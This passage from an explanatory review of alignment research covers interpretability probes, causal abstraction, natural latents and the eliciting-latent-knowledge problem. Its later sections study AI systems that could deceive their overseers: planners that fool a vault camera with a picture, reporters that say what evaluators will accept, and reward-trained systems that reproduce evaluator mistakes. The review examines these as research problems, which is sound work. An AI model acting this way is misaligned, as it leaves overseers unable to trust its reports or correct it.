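| Distributed alignment search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 |

Testing the probe on new data, the usual safeguard, would not have revealed the problem. On sequences left out of the fit, the probe without a penalty still read beliefs about ten times more accurately than the one with a penalty. The same safeguard did give a warning in Llama-2-7B, a language model. A probe without a penalty could read the birth years of famous people from that model, but intervening along the probe's direction worked no better than doing nothing.

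The penalized probe's success is good evidence that the Mess3 network uses the information the probe reads, but weaker evidence that the network uses it *as a belief*. In Mess3, each belief corresponds to exactly one forecast for the next symbol, and Emneby and colleagues intervened just before the network produced its output. A network that had only a forecast at that point would have passed the same test.

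### Belief states in large language models

The transformers in these experiments are tiny, and each was trained on only one process. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues looked for belief states in six openly available language models with up to nine billion weights. They gave each model 20,000 letters generated by a hidden Markov model, and the model had to infer the process from the letters alone. They used 40 such processes and designed 30 of them themselves, so those 30 are unlikely to be in the training data.

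The models' predictions improved for the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. Linear probes trained on later positions could recover the ideal beliefs, with a peak $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99 depending on the model and process. For shuffled and random beliefs, $R^2$ was very low. In two of the four families of processes, the probes recovered the beliefs more accurately than the correct next-letter forecasts alone would allow, so the models held information about the beliefs beyond what those forecasts contain.

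Balcells and colleagues replaced the belief in the last ten positions with a different one. Doing this in the final third of the layers shifted the model's predictions to match the new belief, often about as accurately as the unmodified model's predictions matched the original. Injecting a random belief did not move the predictions to the target. When they made the change in early layers, later layers tended to restore the original predictions.

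These results make it much more likely that belief states occur in practical systems as well as toy ones. But the belief again includes the forecast, which could explain the effect of the interventions. Balcells and colleagues changed the rest of the belief separately and could detect the change in later layers, but they leave open whether it affects predictions beyond the next letter. They also chose processes that language models predict well. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) could read the ideal belief from a smaller model, OLMo-2-1B, but their interventions failed completely, even when they replaced all the activations at the chosen point.

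As in the earlier work, the probes read the current state of the process. A language model that has never seen a process before must also infer the rules of that process from the letters, and these experiments don't show where the model stores those rules.

### How much of a model's activity turns into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, use a different approach that doesn't require labels. Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how small changes in the activations at one layer affect what the model is likely to say, now or later in the text. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, the lens uses

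$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],$$

averaged over a thousand prompts and all positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards. Applying $J_\ell$ and then the model's usual output step produces a ranked list of words for any set of activations. These are the words that the activations would, on average, make the model more likely to say.

In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was asked to copy a sentence about a painting while working out $3^2 - 2$ in its head. Partway through the copying, the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and "seven" in later ones, although neither word appeared in the output. This suggests that the model was carrying out a calculation, not just representing a state. But the lens shows only the intermediate results, not the rule that leads from nine to seven.

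The part of the activations that the lens can describe in a few words accounts for at most 10 per cent of their variance, and for individual concepts the median is 6 to 7 per cent. Even so, this small part largely determines what the model can report. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the representation of an answer the model was about to give, such as a sport it had thought of, for that of another. Swapping only the part the lens can describe put the new answer among the model's top five in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when they swapped the remaining 93 per cent or so at the same strength.

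A component's share of the variance doesn't measure its share of the computation. In Emneby and colleagues' experiment on Llama-2-7B, the penalized probe that worked best in interventions on birth years gave little weight to the largest direction and used one with only about 1/6,700 of its variance. Suppressing what the lens detects gives a better idea of what the lens covers. After this suppression, the model still wrote fluently and understood its input, but had trouble with more complex reasoning.

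The most worrying result for people who want to read a world model is that the lens can miss knowledge that is affecting the model's output at that moment. Gurnee and colleagues had the model continue a passage that called for the past tense. The model used the right tense, but "past" never appeared in the lens. When they asked the model when the events took place, "past" appeared while it was reading the same passage. Probes for whether a model takes a statement to be true try to reach such knowledge directly, but they have their own difficulties.

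### When several explanations fit the same network

Even if an intervention works, a different explanation might have passed the same test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. The networks computed simple logical functions, such as whether exactly one of two inputs is on. A network could compute this by checking that at least one input is on and that they aren't both on, or by checking separately whether only the first is on and whether only the second is on. The researchers found that several algorithms could pass the test for the same network, so passing didn't show which one the network used. One algorithm could also match several different parts of the same network.

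Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a more general result about causal abstraction, a formal version of the intervention test. Causal abstraction uses a map that translates a network's activations into an algorithm's variables. The algorithm counts as a description of the network if changing a variable and making the corresponding change to the activations always lead to the same output. The paper shows that, under fairly mild assumptions, a map that meets this condition exists for any network and any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex.

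The robot that looked up its turns in a table shows how this can happen. The planner, which made the same choices, calculated the chance of at most $k$ falls. Suppose the map labels each row of the table with the chance for its value of $k$, which is 0.383 for $k = 2$ and 0.650 for $k = 3$. Changing the planner's result from 0.383 to 0.650 makes it turn left instead of right. The corresponding change to the table, activating the row for $k = 3$ instead of $k = 2$, also changes "right" to "left". All the other swaps agree too, so the table counts as a robot that calculates probabilities. But the probabilities are only in the map, a problem similar to the one Thobani raised with his rock on the beach.

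The usual reply is to allow only simple maps, nearly always linear ones. This makes the test informative again, because a linear map can do very little calculation of its own and can therefore fail. But the restriction needs a justification. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction is uninformative about a network without an assumption about how networks encode information, and that without linearity, there is no principled way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

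Each part of a network starts by taking weighted sums of its inputs, so it can use linearly encoded information immediately. This seems a good reason to try linear maps first, but networks can also use information that is encoded nonlinearly, as the hand-built transformer does. Whether an encoding is linear also depends on which variable it is taken to encode. Nanda and colleagues imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron equal to the square of a distance. The neuron encodes the distance nonlinearly but encodes its square linearly, and Newton's law uses the square.

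People who want to extract a world model have a more practical reason to insist on simple maps. If translating the robot's activations takes as much knowledge of shelves as predicting falls from scratch, the translation doesn't help. They can also fix the map first and then test it on new kinds of intervention, as Li and colleagues did with impossible Othello boards. But any such restriction can make researchers miss a model that is there, as they did when they used linear probes to look for black and white pieces.

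### What an intervention takes for granted

Richens and colleagues worry that interventional tests may be circular. To judge whether behaviour changed in the right way, an experimenter has to know what the system would do if its model of the world were different. That already assumes the system has a model and uses it in a particular way.

Othello-GPT is an easy case because its task was to predict legal moves, and the rules determine which moves are legal on any board. The warehouse robot is a harder case. Suppose an engineer edits activations that seem to encode the robot's estimate of the chance that a shelf will fall, in order to raise that estimate, and the robot keeps adding boxes. The engineer may have found the wrong activations, or the robot's goals may not include preventing falls. If the robot backs away instead, the activations might encode the chance of a fall, or they might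 only trigger a habit of backing away.

Changing the robot's goal would help distinguish these cases. If the activations encode the chance of a fall, raising them should make the robot avoid the shelf when its goal is to keep shelves up, and choose that shelf when its goal is to bring one down. If they only trigger a habit of backing away, the robot would back away under either goal. But this test, like the queries of Richens and colleagues, works only if the robot adopts the goals it is given.

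## Matching a system's concepts to human concepts

The experiments on Othello and hidden Markov models began with variables people had already chosen, such as the colour of each disc. Someone who wants to know whether a plan will leave a shelf standing also starts with a human concept, but the system that made the plan may represent the warehouse in quite different terms. *Ontology identification* is the problem of finding what in a system's model corresponds to a human concept, if anything does.

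### The diamond example

The standard example is an AI whose designers want it to make as much diamond as possible. They define diamond as carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The AI's first model of the world is a list of atoms, with their elements, positions and bonds, so it can measure diamond by counting the atoms that fit the definition. After the AI learns better physics, its next model contains protons, neutrons and electrons, and a later one might contain only quantum fields. Neither has an entry for "carbon atom", so the goal now refers to something that isn't in the model.

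If the new model describes protons and neutrons, a person could repair the definition of diamond by counting any nucleus with six protons as carbon. Even this requires deciding how to treat carbon nuclei with different numbers of neutrons, which the old model didn't distinguish. If the new model describes quantum fields, the repair would be a long calculation that picks out certain stable patterns. Without a repair, the AI might conclude that no plan produces any diamond and treat all plans as equally good. It might also attach the goal to whatever best matches its past readings, such as the output of its diamond detector. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) discusses how an agent could carry a goal from one model to the next.

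People who want to read a trained system's world model have the concept "carbon atom", but the system may never have had it.

### Theorems that start from a list of variables

The necessity theorems don't address this problem, because someone has to supply the variables before any of them applies. In the theorem of Richens and colleagues, the observer lists the states and writes the goals in terms of them. The resulting estimate of 0.30 is about falls because the observer asked about them. The causal theorem recovers the arrows between variables that someone has already named, and the older results from control theory start from a given set of system states. Levine asks whose *latent variables* (unobserved variables that explain observations) a recovered model would use.

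The answers come back in human terms, but relying on them means assuming that the agent is competent at the goals the observer has in mind. The translation problem is now part of that assumption. Suppose the robot takes "fall" to mean that a load sensor reads zero. It would count a shelf as fallen if a forklift had emptied it, and miss a shelf that had collapsed onto its sensor. The queries would then give the probability of a zero reading, not of a fall. The theorem doesn't cover this robot, because it does badly at the intended goal, but the observer has to notice that.

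The observer's list can also be too coarse. If the chance of a fall depends on temperature but the list only distinguishes sound brackets from cracked ones, the next state depends on more than the listed state and the action, so the theorem doesn't apply to the observer's description.

### Two models of the same aisle

Two models can make identical predictions and still divide the world up differently. Suppose an aisle has 100 brackets in a row. Model A has a variable $b_i$ for each bracket, which is 1 if the bracket is cracked and 0 if it is sound. Model B has a variable $d_i$ for each bracket, which is 1 if the bracket's condition differs from that of the one before it. (The first bracket is compared with a sound one.) Either list determines the other, since

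$$b_i = (d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_i) \bmod 2,$$

so the two models can assign the same probability to every possible inspection report. If a leak cracks brackets 31 to 50, model A contains twenty 1s and model B only two, at 31 and 51. Where damage usually comes in long stretches, model B is the more economical description, and a system under pressure to be brief could well learn it.

Checking whether bracket 40 is cracked takes one variable lookup in model A, but in model B it requires adding up forty variables and checking whether the total is odd. No weighted sum of those variables separates odd totals from even ones, so a linear probe would fail even if every $d_i$ were easy to read. The models also differ under intervention. Repairing bracket 40 changes one variable in model A and two in model B, while changing a single variable in model B reverses the condition of every bracket from that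 position to the end of the aisle.

A system's concepts may not match human concepts. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) traces this worry to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who popularized the point that theories with the same testable predictions can have radically different internal structures.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is that the structure of the world largely determines which concepts are useful, so many kinds of minds will converge on the same ones. *Abstractions are not Natural*, a critique of the hypothesis, describes these abstractions as fairly low-dimensional summaries of the information relevant to prediction. In AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a podcast interview, Wentworth distinguishes this structure in the world from the internal organization of a trained system. The claim that the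 system's organization will reflect the world's structure could therefore be false.

One argument for the hypothesis is based on chaos. In *The Plan* (2023), Wentworth considers a container of gas whose molecules bounce off each other like billiard balls. If an observer is even slightly unsure of the starting positions, collisions soon wipe out almost everything the observer knew, and only the total energy still helps to predict the gas's distant future. Even a more intelligent observer would face this limit without almost perfect knowledge of the starting conditions. A superintelligence and a human physicist therefore both have reason to think in terms of energy.

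The argument is strong for gases, but it depends on a choice of scale. The speed of a gear matters to someone in the same room but not to anyone in another galaxy. Most concepts that people care about are at intermediate scales, like that of the room, where only some details still matter.

Wentworth also thinks that researchers often make networks look hopelessly complex by deciding in advance that neurons, or directions in the activations, are the units of meaning. On this view, researchers have to discover the units by studying both the network and its training environment. They also need to study how people interpret language, because translating a network's concept into English is useful only if people take the English to mean that concept.

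### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell give conditions under which a translation must exist. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to a pair of observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but explain them with different latent variables. A latent $\Lambda$ is *natural* if it satisfies two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Once $\Lambda$ is known, neither observation gives any further information about the other: $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
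- **Redundancy.** Either observation is enough to work out $\Lambda$: there are functions with $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$.

For example, the temperature of a gas at equilibrium can be estimated very precisely from any one of several well-separated regions. Given the temperature, the detailed states of those regions are approximately independent, so temperature is approximately a natural latent.

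The main theorem is that any latent satisfying mediation determines any latent satisfying redundancy. Given the value of Bob's mediating latent, the observations are independent, so $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$ are independent too. But they are always equal, and two independent quantities are always equal only if neither varies. Bob's latent therefore determines the value of Alice's redundant one.

If Alice's latent is natural, she can work it out from any mediating latent Bob might use. Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Bob could use $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. So if Alice wants a mediating latent that she can work out from any mediating latent Bob uses, it must be recoverable from each observation separately, which is the redundancy condition.

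For reading an AI's model, the human concept needs to meet only the redundancy condition, and the AI's latent needs to meet only the mediation condition.

### How much approximation the theorem allows

Exact natural latents are rare, so the approximate version matters more. Let $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ be the information that the observations still share once the mediating latent is known, and let $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ be the uncertainty about the redundant latent that remains after seeing one observation. Then the mediating latent determines the redundant one to within

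$$\epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}} \text{ bits.}$$

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate this with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone flips it 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. Knowing the second batch leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, mostly from cases where the coin is very nearly fair. Anyone who models the coin by its bias can therefore work out that majority with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

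The bound is much worse for facts that leave only weak evidence. Suppose half of all brackets are cracked, and two cameras each read a bracket's condition correctly 90 per cent of the time, with independent errors. One reading leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the crack, so the theorem guarantees a translation only to within 0.94 bits, out of a possible 1. If each camera takes nine independent readings, the bound falls to about 0.009 bits. The theorem is therefore most useful for things that leave plenty of evidence in several places, and gives no useful guarantee for a crack on the back of a bracket, where no camera can see it.

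These bounds are also averages. If two latents agree except in one case in a thousand, where they are independent, the mismatch in an evenly balanced yes-or-no concept adds only about 0.006 bits. Wentworth argues in *The Plan* that approximation is harmless when it holds everywhere, because a planner whose objective is always within $\epsilon$ of the true one will choose a plan within $2\epsilon$ of the best. A small average error doesn't guarantee this, because a planner may steer towards the cases where the concepts differ.

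### What a translation in principle leaves out

The theorem proves that a function exists from one latent to the other. Like the internal model principle, it doesn't limit how hard that function is to find or compute. Models A and B of the aisle determine each other, but that doesn't help a researcher find bracket 40.

Alice and Bob must also divide their observations in the same way, because the division can determine which information is redundant. Suppose two particles are always on the same side of a line, and each side is equally likely. Either particle's position reveals the side, so the side is redundant. But a physicist could also describe the pair by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The distance reveals nothing about the side, so the side is no longer redundant. One reply is that physical locality favours descriptions that keep separate places separate,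 because eyes and cameras don't receive scrambled mixtures of distant events. That probably excludes many strange descriptions, but it is less convincing against centres of mass, which are standard in physics.

The assumption that both agents make the same predictions is harder to defend for a superhuman system, since people want its model mainly because it predicts better than they do. Wentworth and Lorell require the agents to agree only about the two chosen observations, so the theorem can apply to the parts of the world that people already predict well. The condition fails where the robot's blend of vibration and temperature predicts better than every inspector.

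### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) has a similar aim but covers systems of many concepts. Demski's review *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory with the example of an information desk, where clerks answer questions from reference notebooks. Each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps answer. When a guest asks several questions at once, a clerk must fetch every notebook tagged with any of them, and the goal is to fetch as little text as possible.

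Suppose guests can ask for reports on two shelves. Each report contains two yes-or-no facts: whether that shelf is loaded, and whether the brackets came from a bad batch, which is the same for both shelves. If the three facts are independent and each is equally likely to be true or false, each takes one bit to record.

| Arrangement of notebooks | Shelf 1 only | Shelf 2 only | Both shelves |
|---|---|---|---|
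| Everything in one | 3 bits | 3 bits | 3 bits |
| One complete notebook per shelf | 2 bits | 2 bits | 4 bits |
| One for the batch, one per shelf for the load | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3 bits |

Only the last arrangement is as short as possible for every combination of questions. In general, let $\Lambda_A$ be the latent whose tags are the set $A$. For a set of questions $Q$ with answers $X_Q$, the retrieval cost satisfies

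$$\sum_{A \cap Q \neq \emptyset} H(\Lambda_A \mid \text{all } \Lambda_B \text{ with } B \supsetneq A) \;\ge\; H(X_Q).$$

Each notebook counts only for what it adds to the notebooks that have all its tags and more, because a clerk who has it always has those too. A condensation is *perfect* if the two sides are equal for every $Q$.

Eisenstat proves that two perfect condensations of the same answers must match, in the sense that each latent in one is a function of the corresponding latent in the other and the latents above it. In the example, the shared notebook must record the batch in both condensations. But the notebook for shelf 1 could record "loaded" normally when the batch is good and reverse it when the batch is bad. This version would be just as short, and a clerk with both notebooks could still produce the report. However, someone who read only the shelf 1 notebook would learn nothing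 about whether the shelf was loaded.

*A summary of condensation* shows that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of this one. It also shows that a condensation is perfect only if each answer alone is enough to determine every latent that contributes to it. Real concepts rarely meet this standard, so Eisenstat has a more general theorem for imperfect condensations, in which the information in one condensation's latent may be spread over several neighbouring latents in the other condensation.

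In *Research directions in condensation*, Eisenstat explains why ordinary scenes are still difficult. Suppose one latent gives a tree's approximate position and shape, and others give the details of its branches. The two kinds of latent separate cleanly when the tree is much larger than any branch, because an observer can then infer its shape without looking at a particular branch, but not when one branch is a large part of the tree. In such cases, Eisenstat expects each concept in one model to correspond to a small group of concepts in the other, and he would like to test this on less artificial examples.

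Condensation doesn't limit the difficulty of translation either. Demski stipulates that clerks can follow any instructions perfectly and doesn't count their mental effort, so a notebook in a difficult code is as good as one in plain English. No one has shown that training produces condensed models. Wentworth and Lorell argue that systems with limited internal bandwidth or unreliable inputs should tend to use natural latents, but they present this as an intuitive expectation, and the theorems don't depend on it.

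### Measuring whether concepts converge

Wentworth and Lorell point to three kinds of evidence for convergence. Babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must already divide up the world much as the adults who teach them do. Neural networks contain many features that people can interpret. Researchers can also sometimes merge parts of separately trained networks, which would be difficult if their internal representations had little in common.

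*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) looks for convergence between networks by comparing vision models with language models. The vision model gets pictures, the language model gets their captions, and the comparison checks whether both models place the same items close together. Better language models agreed more with vision models, but the highest score was 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the comparison counts ten neighbours for each item, the two models share fewer than two of the ten on average. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference between the models.

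The size of the networks can distort such scores. Another common measure, centred kernel alignment, also runs from 0 to 1. Its uncorrected linear form gives two networks with $d$ random, unrelated activations each a score of about $d/(d+n)$ when they are compared on $n$ inputs. With 4,000 activations and 1,000 inputs, unrelated networks would score about 0.8. When Gröger, Wen and Brbić corrected for such effects in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), most of the convergence in measures of overall geometry disappeared, but the agreement about which items are neighbours remained.

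Results from small networks are also mixed. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on a group theory task that has several related solutions. The networks learned solutions from the same family, but they differed in which ones they learned and in what order, even when they had the same architecture and saw the training data in the same order.

*Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations* (Muttenthaler et al., 2023) compared vision models with people's choices of the odd one out among three pictures. Larger models did not match people noticeably better, while the training data and objective made much more difference. The models represented food and animals well, but not sports equipment or objects associated with royalty. These results are some evidence against the idea that systems converge on human concepts simply by becoming more capable.

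Apart from the small networks trained on group theory, all these networks learned from photographs people chose to take or sentences people wrote. Their similarities may therefore come from human concepts already present in the data. This matters less for a developer who also trains on human data, but it weakens the evidence that very different minds would converge.

### From "dog" to "what the user would endorse"

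"Dog" and "tree" are about the most favourable cases for the hypothesis. Several parts of a photograph of a dog each identify it as a dog, people mostly agree on the label, and there are millions of examples. What a user would endorse after understanding a plan's consequences is a less favourable case. Almost nobody observes it, because users seldom understand all the consequences, and it depends on details such as how long the user would have to think and who would explain the plan.

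Natural latents help show how a system might learn what a user believes instead of what is true. Suppose a user looks at a camera picture and answers two questions about whether a shelf is safe. Each answer largely reveals what the user believes about the shelf, and given that belief, the answers provide little more information about each other. So the belief is approximately a natural latent over the answers. If the back of the bracket has a crack that the picture doesn't show, the shelf's actual condition is not a natural latent over them, and neither is what the user would say after seeing the crack. Collecting more answers would identify the belief more precisely but wouldn't make it more accurate.

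A capable system may well have a concept of what the user would endorse, as well as one of what the user can be led to approve, since predicting people often requires predicting how they will react when they find something out. But a close match between the system's concept of "dog" and ours is weak evidence for this. A slightly wrong boundary for "dog" misclassifies a few wolves, whereas these two concepts agree in most everyday cases and differ most when a plan depends on the user not finding something out.

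## Eliciting latent knowledge

If a system has one concept of what is true and another of what people can be led to believe, anyone who questions it needs answers based on the first. In a 2021 report on this problem, Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wanted a training method that produces honest answers regardless of how a network organizes what it has learned. They also wanted the method to add little to the cost of training, since otherwise people might not use it.

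### The vault and the camera

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses as its main example the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with many sensors and moving parts. People can watch the diamond through a camera, but they can't operate the machinery well enough to stop a skilled thief, so they train a *predictor*. It takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and outputs the footage that would follow. Planning software tries many sequences on the predictor. A second model, trained on human judgements, rates the predicted footage, and the vault carries out the sequence with the best rating.

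People can understand a simple plan, such as shutting a door when someone approaches. But the search also covers plans that nobody can understand, and some of these put a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. Footage of the picture gets the same rating as footage of the diamond. With extra cameras, the software would just search for plans that look good on all of them.

The reporter is a second output attached to the predictor. It shares the predictor's computation of what is happening in the vault and answers questions in English, such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Engineers can train it only on questions they can answer themselves. They might use footage from a vault run by a much weaker AI, whose plans people understand and whose attempts at tampering are obvious. They hope a reporter trained on these easy cases will also answer honestly in the hard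 ones.

To see what could go wrong, suppose the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a set of variables linked by conditional probabilities, and people reason with a different one. The *direct translator* converts the values the predictor has worked out for its own variables into values for the human variables. Finding the right conversion is the ontology identification problem again. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

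| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief throws a cloth over the camera, then leaves with the diamond in hand past a second camera | Cloth, then thief with diamond | No | No |
| A thief slides a picture in front of the camera and takes the diamond | Diamond | No | Yes |

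The two reporters give different answers only in the last case, and engineers can't use that case to favour the honest one, the direct translator. Anyone who labelled that footage would write "yes", so including it would penalize the direct translator for answering correctly. If engineers leave it out, both reporters fit the training data perfectly, so the data don't favour either one.

### What a theorem can contribute

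Engineers trained the predictor to predict camera footage, so no theorem is needed to show that it contains a predictive model of that footage. The question is whether it also represents events that the camera doesn't show.

Christiano and colleagues argue that a predictor must often know about the events behind its observations. To correctly forecast footage of a picture sliding into place, for example, it has to represent the picture somewhere in its computation. They list signs that together make a convincing case that a system knows about something, though they don't define knowledge. The thing should have observable effects that people roughly understand, and some feature of the system's computation should track it reliably. This tracking should be part of why the system predicts well. The system should also be able to use the relevant words as people do, so that a misunderstanding can't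 explain a wrong answer.

The work on belief states in small transformers supports this, but only for hidden facts that affect later observations. Once the picture is in front of the camera, the footage might be the same whether the thief takes the diamond or leaves it. If so, working out which happened would not improve the predictions of a model trained only on footage. In that case an honest reporter could still warn that the camera is blocked, which is probably enough to reject the plan, but there would be no knowledge about the diamond to elicit.

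The theorem of Richens and colleagues is less relevant than it might seem, because it is about agents that pursue goals, and the original problem is about a predictor. One could treat the predictor and planning software together as an agent, but its single goal is about how the footage looks, and the theorem requires competence at many goals about the vault's actual state. To test for this competence, people would have to know where the diamond was after each trial, which they usually find out by looking at the camera. The theorem's guarantee is also weakest for rare events, such as thefts by unfamiliar methods.

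A proof that the predictor represents the diamond's position in every case would give the engineers a reason to keep looking for an honest reporter, but it wouldn't help them recognize one. The direct translator and the human simulator are both attached to the same predictor, so the proof would hold whichever one training had produced.

### An impossibility theorem

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove something stronger about training by feedback. They represent the world as a causal diagram $\mathcal{M}^*$ and the system's beliefs as a second diagram $\mathcal{M}^A$ with the same variables. An answer $y$ to a question about a variable $Y$ is *truthful* if $Y$ really has that value. It is *honest* if the system, given its observations $o$, considers no other value more probable:

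$$P_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid o) \;\ge\; P_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = \hat{y} \mid o) \quad \text{for every possible value } \hat{y}.$$

By this definition, a system that assigns a probability of 0.30 to a theft is honest if it answers "there will be no theft", so a vault's owner would do better to ask for the probability.

One encouraging result is that, in suitable environments, a capable enough system with the evidence to guess $Y$ correctly is honest exactly when it is truthful. Engineers who can't see what a system believes could therefore reward true answers and hope to get honest ones. But the evaluator who gives the reward can only compare the system's answer with their own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training in a pattern the system can learn, then every system that earns the highest possible reward is dishonest, because it has learned to reproduce those mistakes.

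The main theorem covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. An honest system and a system that simulates the evaluator earn the same reward on every training example. If the training method doesn't distinguish between systems that earn equal reward, it may produce either one. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no strategy based only on feedback about behaviour can guarantee an honest system.

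Everitt and Richens, who proved the causal theorem discussed earlier, also worked on this paper, which shows what the theorem leaves open. The theorem's proof takes the agent's goal as given. Here the goal is in doubt, because "say what is true" and "say what the evaluator will accept" are both consistent with everything the system did in training. A system could meet the theorem's conditions, have a perfect model of the vault, and use that model to predict what its evaluator will accept.

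The impossibility theorem is weaker than its title suggests. It shows that a dishonest system is a possible outcome of training, but not that it is a likely one. Real training methods tend to produce some solutions more often than others that score equally well, often in ways that nobody fully understands. The theorem also doesn't apply to methods that examine a system's internal computation. It assumes that people and the system share the same variables, which leaves out the translation problem, although adding that problem would hardly make honesty easier to train.

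### Proposals and counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues developed their proposals through a game between a builder, who suggests a training method, and a breaker, who describes a predictor for which the method would produce a bad reporter. A single plausible counterexample is enough to reject a method. They chose this demanding standard because they worry that methods that work on current systems might fail suddenly on more capable ones.

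The first idea is to get better labels by having someone operate the vault by hand, try to fool other people who are watching, and then label the footage. Suppose people could think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software if they looked for them. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer thinks of flaws 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of any of them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the same wrong answer, and training on the operator's label penalizes it. The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a more diligent person, who checks for all hundred flaws. This reporter does as well as the direct translator on every training example. But if the vault later finds an attack based on some fact about transistors that no person knows, the reporter will wrongly report that the diamond is safe.

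The builder can try to close the gap by having AI assistants teach people about transistors and everything else the predictor has learned. Even if the assistants are perfectly trustworthy, this may require too many resources. For example, a system that could explain to biologists why each protein folds as it does might need far more computation to train than AlphaFold, a network that only predicts the shapes of proteins. The same could be true of the vault, in which case the predictor would always know things that people had not yet had time to learn.

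Better labels alone don't seem to be enough, so the next proposals penalize reporters for how they compute their answers. The human simulator must contain a model of human reasoning, whereas the direct translator needs only something like a dictionary, so a penalty on complexity might favour the translator. The penalty fails if the predictor is large and organized very differently from human thought, because the dictionary then grows while the model of human reasoning stays the same size.

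A penalty on computation has a similar weakness. If the predictor has $10^{13}$ variables and answering a question about the diamond means checking most of them, the direct translator needs trillions of steps. If simulating a person takes ten billion steps, the simulator needs only about a thousandth as many. The translator has an advantage, though, because it can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached. Christiano and colleagues think this advantage might become decisive with cleverly chosen training questions, hard enough that simulating a person takes a lot of computation, but they leave the question open.

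Another proposal uses the order of the predictor's computations. The predictor computes the footage last, so a reporter that depends on the footage is suspect. An honest reporter can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, but a human simulator needs the predicted footage, because it might reveal the theft, for example if the fake picture later tears. Engineers could penalize reporters for using variables that the predictor computes late.

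The counterexample is a careful thief who tampers with the camera first, then steals the diamond only if nobody will notice. After the tampering, the predictor can already predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe depends on what the thief does next. A reporter trained to answer early could learn to output "safe" as soon as it detects that either the diamond will be there or people will think it is. In training, the diamond is there exactly when people think it is, so this shortcut saves time and never causes an error.

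The last approach is to compare a reporter's answers across many inputs. Two plans might differ only slightly, with the tampering visible on camera in one and hidden in the other. If a reporter mentions tampering only when it is visible, the comparison shows that the reporter isn't honest. But a dishonest reporter could learn to give answers that pass every consistency check people know how to apply. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a reporter always exists and that it might sometimes be easier to learn than an honest one, though they call this argument far from conclusive.

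At the time, Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that the problem had a worst-case solution. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 proposals, awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, and spent $274,000 in total, including smaller payments for honourable mentions.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) is a more recent attempt to get honesty through training on behaviour. It trains a language model on feedback from evaluators of varying quality, rather than from a single evaluator, and tells the model how good each one is. In use, the model answers as though to an ideal evaluator, better than any in training. This seems promising because better evaluators make fewer mistakes, so the natural extrapolation is to an evaluator who knows the truth. But the training feedback is also consistent with extrapolating to a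 person with excellent tools who still can't recognize an attack based on physics that nobody understands. The breaker's objection to better labels applies here too.

### Beliefs and other representations

All these proposals treat the predictor as having one picture of the world, which a reporter either translates or ignores. In *Two challenges for ELK*, Shiller points out that a capable system probably contains many representations that it doesn't believe. To protect a diamond, it might track what a thief thinks is happening, what a guard thinks, and what another AI with the same sensors would conclude. A reporter could learn to read one of these instead of the system's own beliefs.

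Suppose that the guard was right about the diamond in every training example. A reporter that reads the predictor's activations for the belief it attributes to the guard will have a perfect record in training, but will go wrong the first time a thief deceives the guard. This would be an honest mistake in a sense, since the reporter isn't simulating the person who asks the question. Shiller adds that a system might spread its opinions over several specialized parts, with no single part holding the overall view. A reporter might then rely on whichever part was usually right in training, much as someone might predict how a closely divided senate will vote by asking only the member with the deciding vote.

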